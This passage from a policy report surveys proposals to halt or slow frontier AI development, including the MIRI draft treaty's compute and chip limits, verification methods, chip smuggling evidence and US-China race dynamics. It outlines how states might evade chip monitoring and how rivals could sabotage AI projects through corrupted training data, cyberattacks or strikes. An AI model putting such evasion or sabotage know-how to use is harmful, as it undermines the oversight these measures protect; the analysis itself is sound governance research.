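| More than 10^24 | Banned, apart from authorized exceptions |
| More than 10^23 of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it, including DeepSeek's V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much. The technical body running the treaty could exempt activities it considered safe, such as training self-driving cars or medical systems.

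Monitoring chips would make these limits enforceable. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would register every such cluster, with its location, the type and number of chips, and serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to the data center.

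The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. Running at a realistic speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. A hobbyist could therefore train a small model without permission, but 16 unmonitored chips would be too slow to train a large one. Whether inspectors could find every larger cluster is a separate problem of verification.

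### Forbidden research

The draft would also restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on spreading training across many small sites, and on making faster or more efficient AI chips. Officials would classify each activity as prohibited or allowed under monitoring. People could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

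To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and auditors could work inside former AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so they think tracking many of the most important people is feasible. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they cite precedents such as the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made much information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and a 1975 conference where biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous genetic experiments.

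These precedents offer limited reassurance. The biologists voluntarily gave up a narrow set of experiments, whereas the MIRI draft would end many researchers' main line of work. Much of the relevant knowledge is already public. In the United States, a ban on publishing would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge.

### Leaving the treaty or staying out

The United States and China would initially form the Executive Council, which could add members. Council decisions would need consensus, so each member would have a veto. Other countries could suggest amendments, but the council could adopt changes without their consent. Scher and colleagues argue that fewer vetoes allow faster decisions and that the arrangement reflects who leads in AI. However, a country such as India or Brazil would have to accept that two other governments could change the treaty after it joined.

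A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. According to the proposal, this goes beyond the withdrawal rules found in earlier treaties. The aim is to prevent a country from joining, building up its chip industry and then leaving to develop superintelligence. However, a government determined to leave might also refuse to give up its chips.

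Countries that never joined would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could still rent monitored chips in member states. If credible evidence showed that anyone was trying to build superintelligence, members could take "protective actions". They would ordinarily impose sanctions and appeal to the Security Council first. After that, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data center. The response would have to be proportionate and could not lead to annexation or regime change.

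Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. A country outside the treaty would not have made that promise or given its consent under international law. If Russia stayed out, for example, a strike on a Russian data center could start a war with a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues accept that danger because they consider superintelligence built anywhere a threat to everyone. They also argue that stating the consequences clearly makes governments less likely to risk them.

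### Why a fixed compute limit weakens

A fixed limit on training compute restricts capability less over time, because better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues used an estimate that the compute needed falls to a third each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) gives a newer estimate, that it falls to about a sixth each year. If that continues, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in a year.

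| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Today's model would exceed a limit of 10^24 by a factor of 100. But after about two years and seven months, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit. With threefold yearly gains, this would take a little over four years.

Regulators could lower the limit sixfold every year to compensate. After three years, a limit that began at 10^24 operations would be about 4.6 × 10^21. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in less than four days, and under the MIRI draft nobody would monitor them. Regulators would therefore have to tighten the rule on chip clusters too, until inspectors were looking for equipment that many small businesses own.

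This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as computing power. If the restrictions worked, efficiency would improve much more slowly than in the table. But progress is uneven, and a single leak could matter a great deal. Scher and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the transformer, the network design behind most current models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

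A fixed compute threshold in an agreement could miss some of the most capable systems in the world. California's SB 53, for example, uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer. Inspectors would also need developers' records, since Scher and colleagues found too little public data to estimate many models' training compute with confidence.

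Developers also need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. An agreement that limits how many chips developers can use for experiments might therefore remain effective longer than one that limits only the size of each training run.

### Power, lost benefits and rigidity

Critics of a halt worry that it would give governments dangerous powers. Under the MIRI draft, officials would know the location of every large AI cluster, approve medium-sized training runs and track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. They suggest limiting the new powers through narrow mandates, transparency and joint oversight by several countries. Their reply is strongest if a company is close to building a superintelligence it can control. It is weaker if that is decades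 away, because the surveillance would begin long before the danger it is meant to prevent.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would also deprive the world of some of AI's benefits. Hospitals could use existing models and new specialized ones, but not a more capable general model that might help doctors. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues consider it worthwhile even if the chance of extinction is only 10 percent. Someone who agrees with the superforecasters, most of whom put the chance well below 1 percent, might weigh the lost benefits differently.

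Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days both the United States and China would have to approve the change. Either country could therefore block a tighter limit as algorithms improve, or keep restrictions in place after the danger had passed. The draft describes the difficulty of loosening the rules as protection against short-term pressure.

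The draft's assumption that people can safely keep running existing models may already be out of date. It was based on models as of August 2025, which did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. According to Kokotajlo, models now write almost all the code at OpenAI and Anthropic. If current models can substantially speed up AI research, a treaty would have to control how companies use them as well as how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues warned that delay would make this more intrusive monitoring necessary.

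### Threatening sabotage instead

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, doubt that governments would keep a promise to stop developing advanced AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and that without good verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The paper also rejects an American crash program to build superintelligence first, on the grounds that China would not wait passively for the result.

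"Superintelligence Strategy" expects rivals to sabotage any project that threatens to give one country lasting dominance or to escape control. It calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government would start by spying on the project. It might then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data center's cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb the data center. The paper argues that this threat would deter governments from starting such a project, because their rivals would be sure to disable it.

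Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists because data centers are hard to hide or defend. They propose making it safer without first negotiating a treaty. Each side would explain in advance what it would attack, place large data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary chatbot service by mistake.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but identifies several problems. Sabotage could escalate into military conflict, and it would probably slow AI progress without stopping it permanently. If developers protected their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

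Secret sabotage is also a poor warning. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide an attack, but a developer that mistakes sabotage for a software bug will fix the bug and continue. A government could also mistake a bug for sabotage and retaliate for an attack that never happened. If efficient algorithms allow a dangerous project to run without an unusually large data center, rivals may not notice it.

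Deterrence and a treaty overlap. The MIRI draft ultimately relies on force, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the fear of sabotage to make governments accept inspections. They hope that countries will eventually develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision. But under a treaty, a government would know in advance that a training run of 10^25 operations is forbidden, while under deterrence alone it would have to guess how large a run its rivals would tolerate.

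## Could one country check that another is keeping an agreement?

One country can already detect most of another's large AI data centers, but it cannot reliably tell what the chips inside are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that nobody can yet verify rules on data-center computation, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Small secret sites may remain a problem even then.

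### Why inspectors would start with chips

A developer needs data, algorithms and computing power to train a frontier model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and leave little trace. Computing power comes from physical chips that inspectors can count, and large clusters of them draw enough electricity for outsiders to notice.

Few companies can make the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Monitors at these companies' factories could keep a fairly complete count of new chips.

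However, inspectors can't tell how a chip has been used just by locating it. Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, which helps them tell reactor fuel from weapons material. As *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, inspectors at a data center would find no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted computation from a forbidden one. They would need trustworthy records of what the chips had computed.

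### How large a site would inspectors have to find?

The answer depends on the limit in the agreement. Suppose it bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, as the MIRI draft treaty would. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so the calculation is:

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days

A thousand chips would finish in 29 days, and 16 chips would take about five years. MIRI's estimate of about two years for 16 chips implies roughly 10^15 operations a second per chip, which an H100 can reach only with less precise arithmetic. The table repeats the calculation for other sites and for a limit of 10^26. The power figures assume about one kilowatt per chip, including its share of the rest of the server.

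| H100 chips | Power | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | 495 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for detecting sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site that could complete a run of 10^26 operations within a few months would be larger than that, but a site with about 1,000 H100s could break the 10^24 limit in a month. A stricter limit therefore requires much more intrusive checking, because inspectors have to account for smaller clusters they cannot expect to see from space. Newer chips make this harder, since one Nvidia B200 does the work of more than two H100s.

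### Shavit's proposal

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University worked out how a government might check a training run without seeing a company's secrets. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a system with three parts:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that inspectors can check later.
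2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors choose chips at random and check that a declared run explains each snapshot, if necessary by repeating part of the training.
3. Governments track new chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. If 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips were used in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 chips would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. This assumes that the chips' logs are accurate and that each chip used in the run recorded a snapshot during it.

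Shavit presented the design as a list of problems to solve instead of a finished system. Hundreds of thousands of chips already in use might lack the necessary security features. The proposed system also could not control a model after training, because people can copy its weights without leaving a trace.

### Several imperfect methods

Later researchers have proposed combining methods so that one can catch what another misses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers: security features in chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors that measure activities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images and public records would supplement them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware-related methods. The table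 draws mainly on these two assessments.

| Method | What exists | What needs more work | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and supply-chain records | Trade data and sellers' records | A shared registry and tamper-resistant location checks | The size and location of a country's AI capacity |
| Satellite and power data | Detection of large sites | Finding small sites and distinguishing AI from other heavy power use | Little from satellites; power records show when a site is busy |
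| Inspections | Visits are possible now if the host agrees | Ways to check large amounts of hardware | Equipment, security arrangements and technical methods |
| On-chip reporting | Activity counters and some security features | Secure meters that work across large clusters | Models, data and code, if the security fails |
| Checks of declared training runs | Early methods for repeating parts of a run | Secure and efficient methods for frontier models | Weights, training data and methods, unless the check protects them |
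| Protected whistleblowers | Governments could start programs now | Protection from a hostile state | Whatever employees know, and possibly their identities |

Ansari found that the methods a treaty would most need, such as secure on-chip meters and proof of how a model was trained, are among the least developed. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful and outline a possible answer to every technical obstacle they identify. But they expect determined states could get around the hardware-based layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress.

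### Counting chips and finding buildings

A registry would give each advanced chip an identity number and record its location and owner. Existing chips would be the hardest to register. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further research could identify the owners of many of the others, but would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Some of those chips probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide.

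This problem should shrink if governments start tracking new chips soon. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If total capacity kept growing at that rate and the registry covered every new chip, today's chips would provide only about a sixth of the world's AI computing power in two years. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so those chips could by then train more capable models than they can now.

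A registry entry is useful only if the chip stays where its owner says it is. Trusted servers can check this by sending the chip a coded question and timing its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometers away. Ansari considers a software version of this check nearly ready and cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

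A country can use satellites to look for another country's data centers without its permission. In one study, software that searched satellite images found every known data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Large sites have distinctive cooling equipment, while small ones can look like ordinary commercial buildings. The sample was small and intelligence agencies may do better, so 10 megawatts is a rough guide to what satellites can detect.

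Electricity records can help identify AI training centers if utilities cooperate, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw power steadily. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would falsely identify a site as an AI training center. Even a correct identification doesn't show what the site is training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that methods used without access to a site cannot reliably detect violations in software.

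### Looking inside a data center

Inspectors can already visit a data center, count its chips and check that some are switched off. To find out what the chips that are running are being used for, they need either data from the chips themselves or measurements from nearby equipment.

Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, and its "confidential computing" features protect data while the chip is using it and can prove which software is running. But the counters were built to find faults, not to stop a government from falsifying them. Ansari reports that the confidential computing features do not yet cover jobs spread across several chips, and frontier training uses hundreds or thousands of chips.

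Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure reporting, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common. If work began in January 2027, the chips would become common sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. A rival government would also have to believe that the new circuits did nothing besides reporting. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

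They see more promise in separate monitoring devices, which both sides could build from simpler parts and examine together. They think a focused effort might produce and install some within months, though the cost and difficulty of using them on a large scale are uncertain. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops one such approach, which records the data that enters and leaves an AI cluster. The records could later help check what the cluster computed, but the method does not address undeclared chips.

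To keep these checks from exposing a model, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that both countries would build and guard together. It would work roughly as follows:

1. While a cluster runs, the monitoring equipment calculates a short code from its data and software. The code reveals nothing about them, but in practice no other data would produce the same code.
2. The other country receives the code.
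3. Later, the developer sends the encrypted data and software to the neutral data center, which checks that they match the code.
4. Programs that both sides have agreed on check whether the work followed the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

This would let China check an American training run without obtaining the model, and vice versa. It would also create a very attractive target for spies, because one building would handle both countries' secrets. Harack and colleagues therefore list security against highly sophisticated attacks among the main research needs.

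### Employees who report violations

Whistleblower programs need little new technology. An agreement could give employees a confidential way to report a forbidden project, along with money, legal protection or a safe place to live. Baker and colleagues would limit these reports to violations and keep them private, so that employees do not publish trade secrets. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies.

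This method works better when more people know about the project. Suppose each person has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 87 percent with 100 people involved, but only 18 percent with 10. A government can also choose loyal staff and threaten their families, so the real chances could be much lower. As AI takes over more research, secret projects may need fewer people, which would weaken this method further.

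### Chip smuggling as a test

US export controls are a practical test of whether governments can keep track of AI chips. On December 3, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing on how well those controls work. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had publicly acknowledged smuggling to China, after long denying it.

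Huang denied that Nvidia had broken the export rules or knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who were diverting them to China. He also rejected Elizabeth Warren's accusation that he had lied about the issue (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia board members and signaled that their investigation was far from over (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

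Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them in an audit in late 2025, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips by visiting more warehouses. But two of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from these statements. A shared registry and independent inspections should prevent disputes of this kind.

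Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, according to *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), so tracking only a manufacturer's direct sales is not enough. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says the hearings did not establish how many chips reached China, which is the most important number.

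Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two estimates. One starts with alleged smuggling cases and adjusts for undetected ones. The other multiplies the estimated number of sellers in China by how much each sells.

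Publicly alleged smuggling cases add up to almost 300,000 H100s, but more than a third of those are chips that Nvidia could not initially find at Megaspeed. If Nvidia did find nearly all of them later, the total is much smaller. The estimate also depends heavily on what share of smuggling gets detected, which Epoch AI put at between 10 and 80 percent, partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The low and high estimates differ by about 1.3 million H100s, which is 1,300 times as many as the 29-day run in the example needs.

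Trade records can reveal some of what sellers miss. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries sometimes record the same shipment differently, so the mismatch does not prove smuggling, but investigators can use it to decide where to look.

In one respect, chips are harder to track under the export controls than they would be under a treaty, because China has not agreed to the controls and does not forbid the resale of smuggled chips. A country that joined a treaty would have to register its chips and admit inspectors. But if its government decided to cheat, it could use the same kinds of middlemen with far more resources. The smuggling figures therefore show how poor current tracking is, but not how well a purpose-built system would work.

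### Improving the export checks

Tracking chips may be more feasible than the industry has suggested. Huang testified that Nvidia had deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking required by the proposed Chip Security Act. The industry's trade group had called the requirements "potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account or put any such assurance in writing.

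The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would require a way to check exported chips within a year of becoming law. Officials could choose among methods such as location signals and "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that audits should be random or come at very short notice, as nuclear inspections can, but the bill does not require this.

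*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends using better export checks to test methods that an international agreement might later need. Remote video inspections of data centers, for example, are already fairly well established and intrusive mainly during setup. Audits of how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer would be new. They could matter because Chinese companies have rented chips located abroad, which was generally legal until the Commerce Department tightened its rules in November.

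### What could still escape notice

Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret sites the weakest point of any agreement based on chips. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared data centers become more expensive as the limit falls, but both remain possible because inspectors know where to look. Unknown sites get much harder to find as they get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government actively hiding a site could keep 10,000 to 100,000 H100s secret, although the largest such sites would be difficult to conceal.

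Efficient algorithms make smaller sites matter more. Developers have also trained modestly sized models across distant locations over ordinary internet connections. Harack and colleagues assume this will eventually work well for large models too, so their proposals cover small data centers as well as large ones. Covering both makes the plans more robust but greatly increases the number of buildings to monitor. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. That limit makes monitoring more manageable but would miss the 1,000-chip run in the example.

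Nuclear inspectors face secret sites too, and governments have accepted agreements without being sure they would catch every violation. Ansari recommends a similar standard for AI, under which equipment would not have to be tamper-proof but would reliably show signs of tampering. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI development on thousands of specialized chips might be no harder than the problems arms control has already managed. That preparation includes developing affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets and setting up an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could expand quickly.

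### Which promises are easiest to check?

At known sites, a complete halt would be easier to verify than a slower pace of development. Inspectors can confirm that a building has no power without understanding AI, but to verify a slower pace they have to know what each training run does and how capable the resulting model is. Both kinds of agreement would still have to deal with secret sites.

According to Harack and colleagues, governments can already verify contributions to a joint project because members can see how the project uses their money and equipment. A CERN-style laboratory could therefore start without new monitoring technology, but a ban on frontier research anywhere else would require it.

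Rules on AI weapons are the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification even after five years of work, because the devices move around and armed forces keep their workings secret. If Trump and Xi did agree in Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, neither country currently has a good way to confirm that the other is complying.

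## Why do governments that see the danger still not agree?

Better inspections would make an agreement easier to keep, but governments would first have to want one. A government can believe that racing to build superintelligence is dangerous and still decide to race, because holding back is also dangerous if its rival doesn't. A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

### A race between two countries

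Suppose two equally capable countries each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, the outcome is worth 70 to each. Leading is worth 100, trailing is worth 20, and a disaster is worth −100 to both.

If both race, each has an even chance of leading, so without a disaster it could expect 60, halfway between 100 and 20. But both cut corners, and the chance of disaster is 30 percent. Each country therefore expects:

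0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × (−100) = 12

A country that races alone can take more care. Suppose the chance of disaster is then 10 percent. The racer's expected payoff is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, and the other country's is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. The table shows the same calculation for a 20 percent chance of disaster.

| Chance of disaster if only one country races | A country's choice | Its result if the other holds back | Its result if the other races |
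|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back | 70 | 8 |
| 10% | Race | 80 | 12 |
| 20% | Hold back | 70 | −4 |
| 20% | Race | 60 | 12 |

At 10 percent, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and expect 12, although both would have preferred the 70 they could expect from keeping an agreement. AI companies face the same prisoner's dilemma. Inspections could solve it even if they often failed. If a country has a 15 percent chance of discovering its rival's secret project in time to start racing too, the rival expects about 70 from cheating, which is no better than keeping the agreement.

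At 20 percent, a country that races against one that holds back expects 60, less than the 70 it would get if both held back. But a country that holds back alone expects −4, so it will race if it thinks the other will. With these numbers, each country needs to be at least 62 percent confident that the other will hold back before it does so itself. Two governments that prefer an agreement can therefore still race because they distrust each other.

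In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when governments cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Frontier models are hard to classify as defensive or offensive, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own systems or break into someone else's.

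In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model an AI race in which each team decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the chance of disaster. More teams can make the race more dangerous, as can more enmity, meaning how much each team would mind another's victory. The danger also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, partly because a team that knows it is narrowly behind has a reason to give up more safety to catch up. Inspectors might therefore do better to report only whether each country is within the agreed limit, not how close it is to winning.

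The two-country model leaves out a lot. Real governments can slow down partly, watch what happens and change course, which usually makes cooperation easier. The United States also starts ahead, and each country contains several competing companies. The results also depend on the invented numbers. If joint restraint were worth 85 instead of 70, neither country would want to race alone even at 10 percent. Perhaps most importantly, the model assumes that both governments agree about the danger.

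### Amodei's plan and Beijing's reply

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a way to slow AI development without losing to China. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps: independent evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits for companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. As *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains, Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies were six months ahead, for example, they could spend that time on extra safety work.

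According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei had argued in 2023 that chip controls could buy time for safety, and he now asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and the use of data centers abroad. He expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, People's Daily, 2026). But he also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

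Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the paper that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organization, asked more neutrally what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wants it while denying China computing power.

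Amodei's plan makes sense if American companies would use a longer lead to work on safety, but Beijing can't be sure they would. Amodei warned that a Chinese lead could let China dominate democracies militarily, and Chinese officials can reason the same way about an American lead. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, says a growing American advantage might make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report that raised the possibility of China attacking Taiwan or disrupting American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. This is speculative, but it gives reason to doubt that a longer lead always makes the leader safer.

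Beijing's reply is weak evidence that it would reject a fairer offer, because state media could easily criticize an American executive who wanted to restrict Chinese competitors. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, suggest that China's position could change as its own companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their models.

### Why talks are difficult

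The essay also came out at a bad time, days after the FBI and other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. ABC News reported that China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said distillation was common, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

Some of the distrust concerns companies rather than governments. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that AI would probably soon match his skill at writing specialized code. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he kept working on AI because other companies would continue anyway. Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI available to everyone. American developers say similar things about their competitors.

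Official talks have practical problems too. ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that the 2024 talks failed partly because the Americans wanted to discuss technical matters and the Chinese wanted a broader conversation. Several Chinese agencies oversee AI, so American officials can't easily tell who has authority to negotiate. Seth Center, who led the American team, considered China's "heavily 'scripted' approach" unsuitable for such a new subject. Past promises also make each side cautious. In 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking, but American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement.

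### Chips as protection and as containment

The United States began broadly restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the Biden administration's policy as containment, driven partly by the belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. Supporters see the controls as protection against a military rival. In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told a Senate foreign relations panel that chips and chipmaking tools were the most important factor under American control that could let China catch up.

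The restrictions seem to matter. A 2026 Anthropic policy paper argued that democracies should defend their lead in computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would supply 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Chinese developers still stay close to the frontier, which Anthropic attributes to smuggled chips, rented computing power and distillation.

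ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the assumption that the next two years will decide the contest. Amodei warned in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the newer paper focuses on 2028. If the decisive period keeps getting pushed back, emergency restrictions could become permanent, and China would have more time to build its own chip industry.

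Beijing sees the US chip controls as an obstacle to economic growth as well as a military problem. China has often asked the United States to relax them as a condition for discussing AI. A Chinese government adviser told ChinaTechNews that this condition might no longer be necessary, because Chinese companies had released a series of impressive models since April. That could make talks easier to start, but it would also reduce what the United States could gain by offering chips.

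*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. In the two-country model, an agreement that froze today's positions might be worth closer to 20 than 70 to China. A threat could make racing less attractive to China. Washington could also offer something that would make restraint more attractive, such as letting Chinese companies buy advanced chips for data centers that inspectors monitor. The danger is that China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed.

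Amodei has not offered that exchange. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he again asked the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping export controls.

### A president who expects to win

Two months before he endorsed "minimum guardrails", Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He has also argued that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the House speaker, likewise said that the country would lose its edge under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

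This objection is strongest against rules that bind only American companies. A limit on both countries could preserve the American lead, which is one reason China might refuse it. But a president who sees no danger has little reason to want a mutual limit either. If he expects an 80 percent chance of leading and no chance of disaster, racing is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84 to him in the model, more than the 70 he would get from joint restraint. He would turn down an agreement even if inspectors could verify it perfectly, so better verification can't replace agreement about the risk. If he expected a 30 percent chance of disaster, racing would be worth only about 29, and he would prefer joint restraint.

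### Who would make the rules?

The United States, which voted against the UN's panel, wants to deal with China directly. China prefers the UN, where many developing countries share its interest in wider access to technology. In July 2026, China and 28 other countries also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to ChinaTechNews.

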